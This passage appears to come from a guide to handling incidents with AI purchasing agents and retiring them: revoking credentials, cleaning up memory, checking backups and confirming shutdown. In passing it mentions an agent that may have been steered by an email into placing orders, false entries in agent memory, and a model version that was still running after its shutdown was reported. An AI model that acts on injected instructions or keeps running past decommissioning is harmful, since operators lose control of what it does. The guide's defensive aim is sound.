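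The distinction helps little at the start of an incident, though. When the purchasing company discovers the toner orders, it doesn't know whether an email caused them or the agent misread an old request. Either way, it has to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save the evidence. The cause matters later, when engineers choose a fix and lawyers decide which reports to make. A company that uses agents should therefore follow the practices for both kinds of incident and classify the case afterwards.

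A company should also prepare for harm caused by someone else's agent. SANS suggests asking whether the incident plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including who to call, what to request and what the company would owe its customers.

### Withdrawing the agent

When the purchasing company replaces its agent, it should set a date after which the old one accepts no new requests, and give every open order to an employee or the new agent. It should then remove the old agent from the registry and cancel its credentials with the mail system, the order system, the payment system and any outside tools. Refusing keys that aren't in the registry protects the company if somebody forgets to cancel one.

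The company also has to remove the old identity from other agents' lists of trusted senders and redirect that identity's mailbox to a person, since suppliers will keep writing to it.

Some entries in the agent's memory may be worth keeping, such as a supplier's delivery times, but copying the whole memory into the new agent would also copy any false entries. An employee should check the useful entries and move them to the supplier register. The company can then delete the rest, along with the agent's files in any vendor's system. It should keep the logs for as long as the law or a possible investigation requires, because a fraud may be discovered months later.

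Backups can undo this work. If the company restores an old copy of its servers a year later, the agent may start again with its old rules and memory. The instructions for restoring a backup should therefore include comparing it with the current registry.

Someone also has to check that the agent is gone. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the model family behind the Hugging Face breach had been shut down, but on 29 July the company found and shut down another version. The purchasing company can search its systems for running copies, try each old key to confirm it no longer works, and then set an alert for any later use of those keys, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use them.
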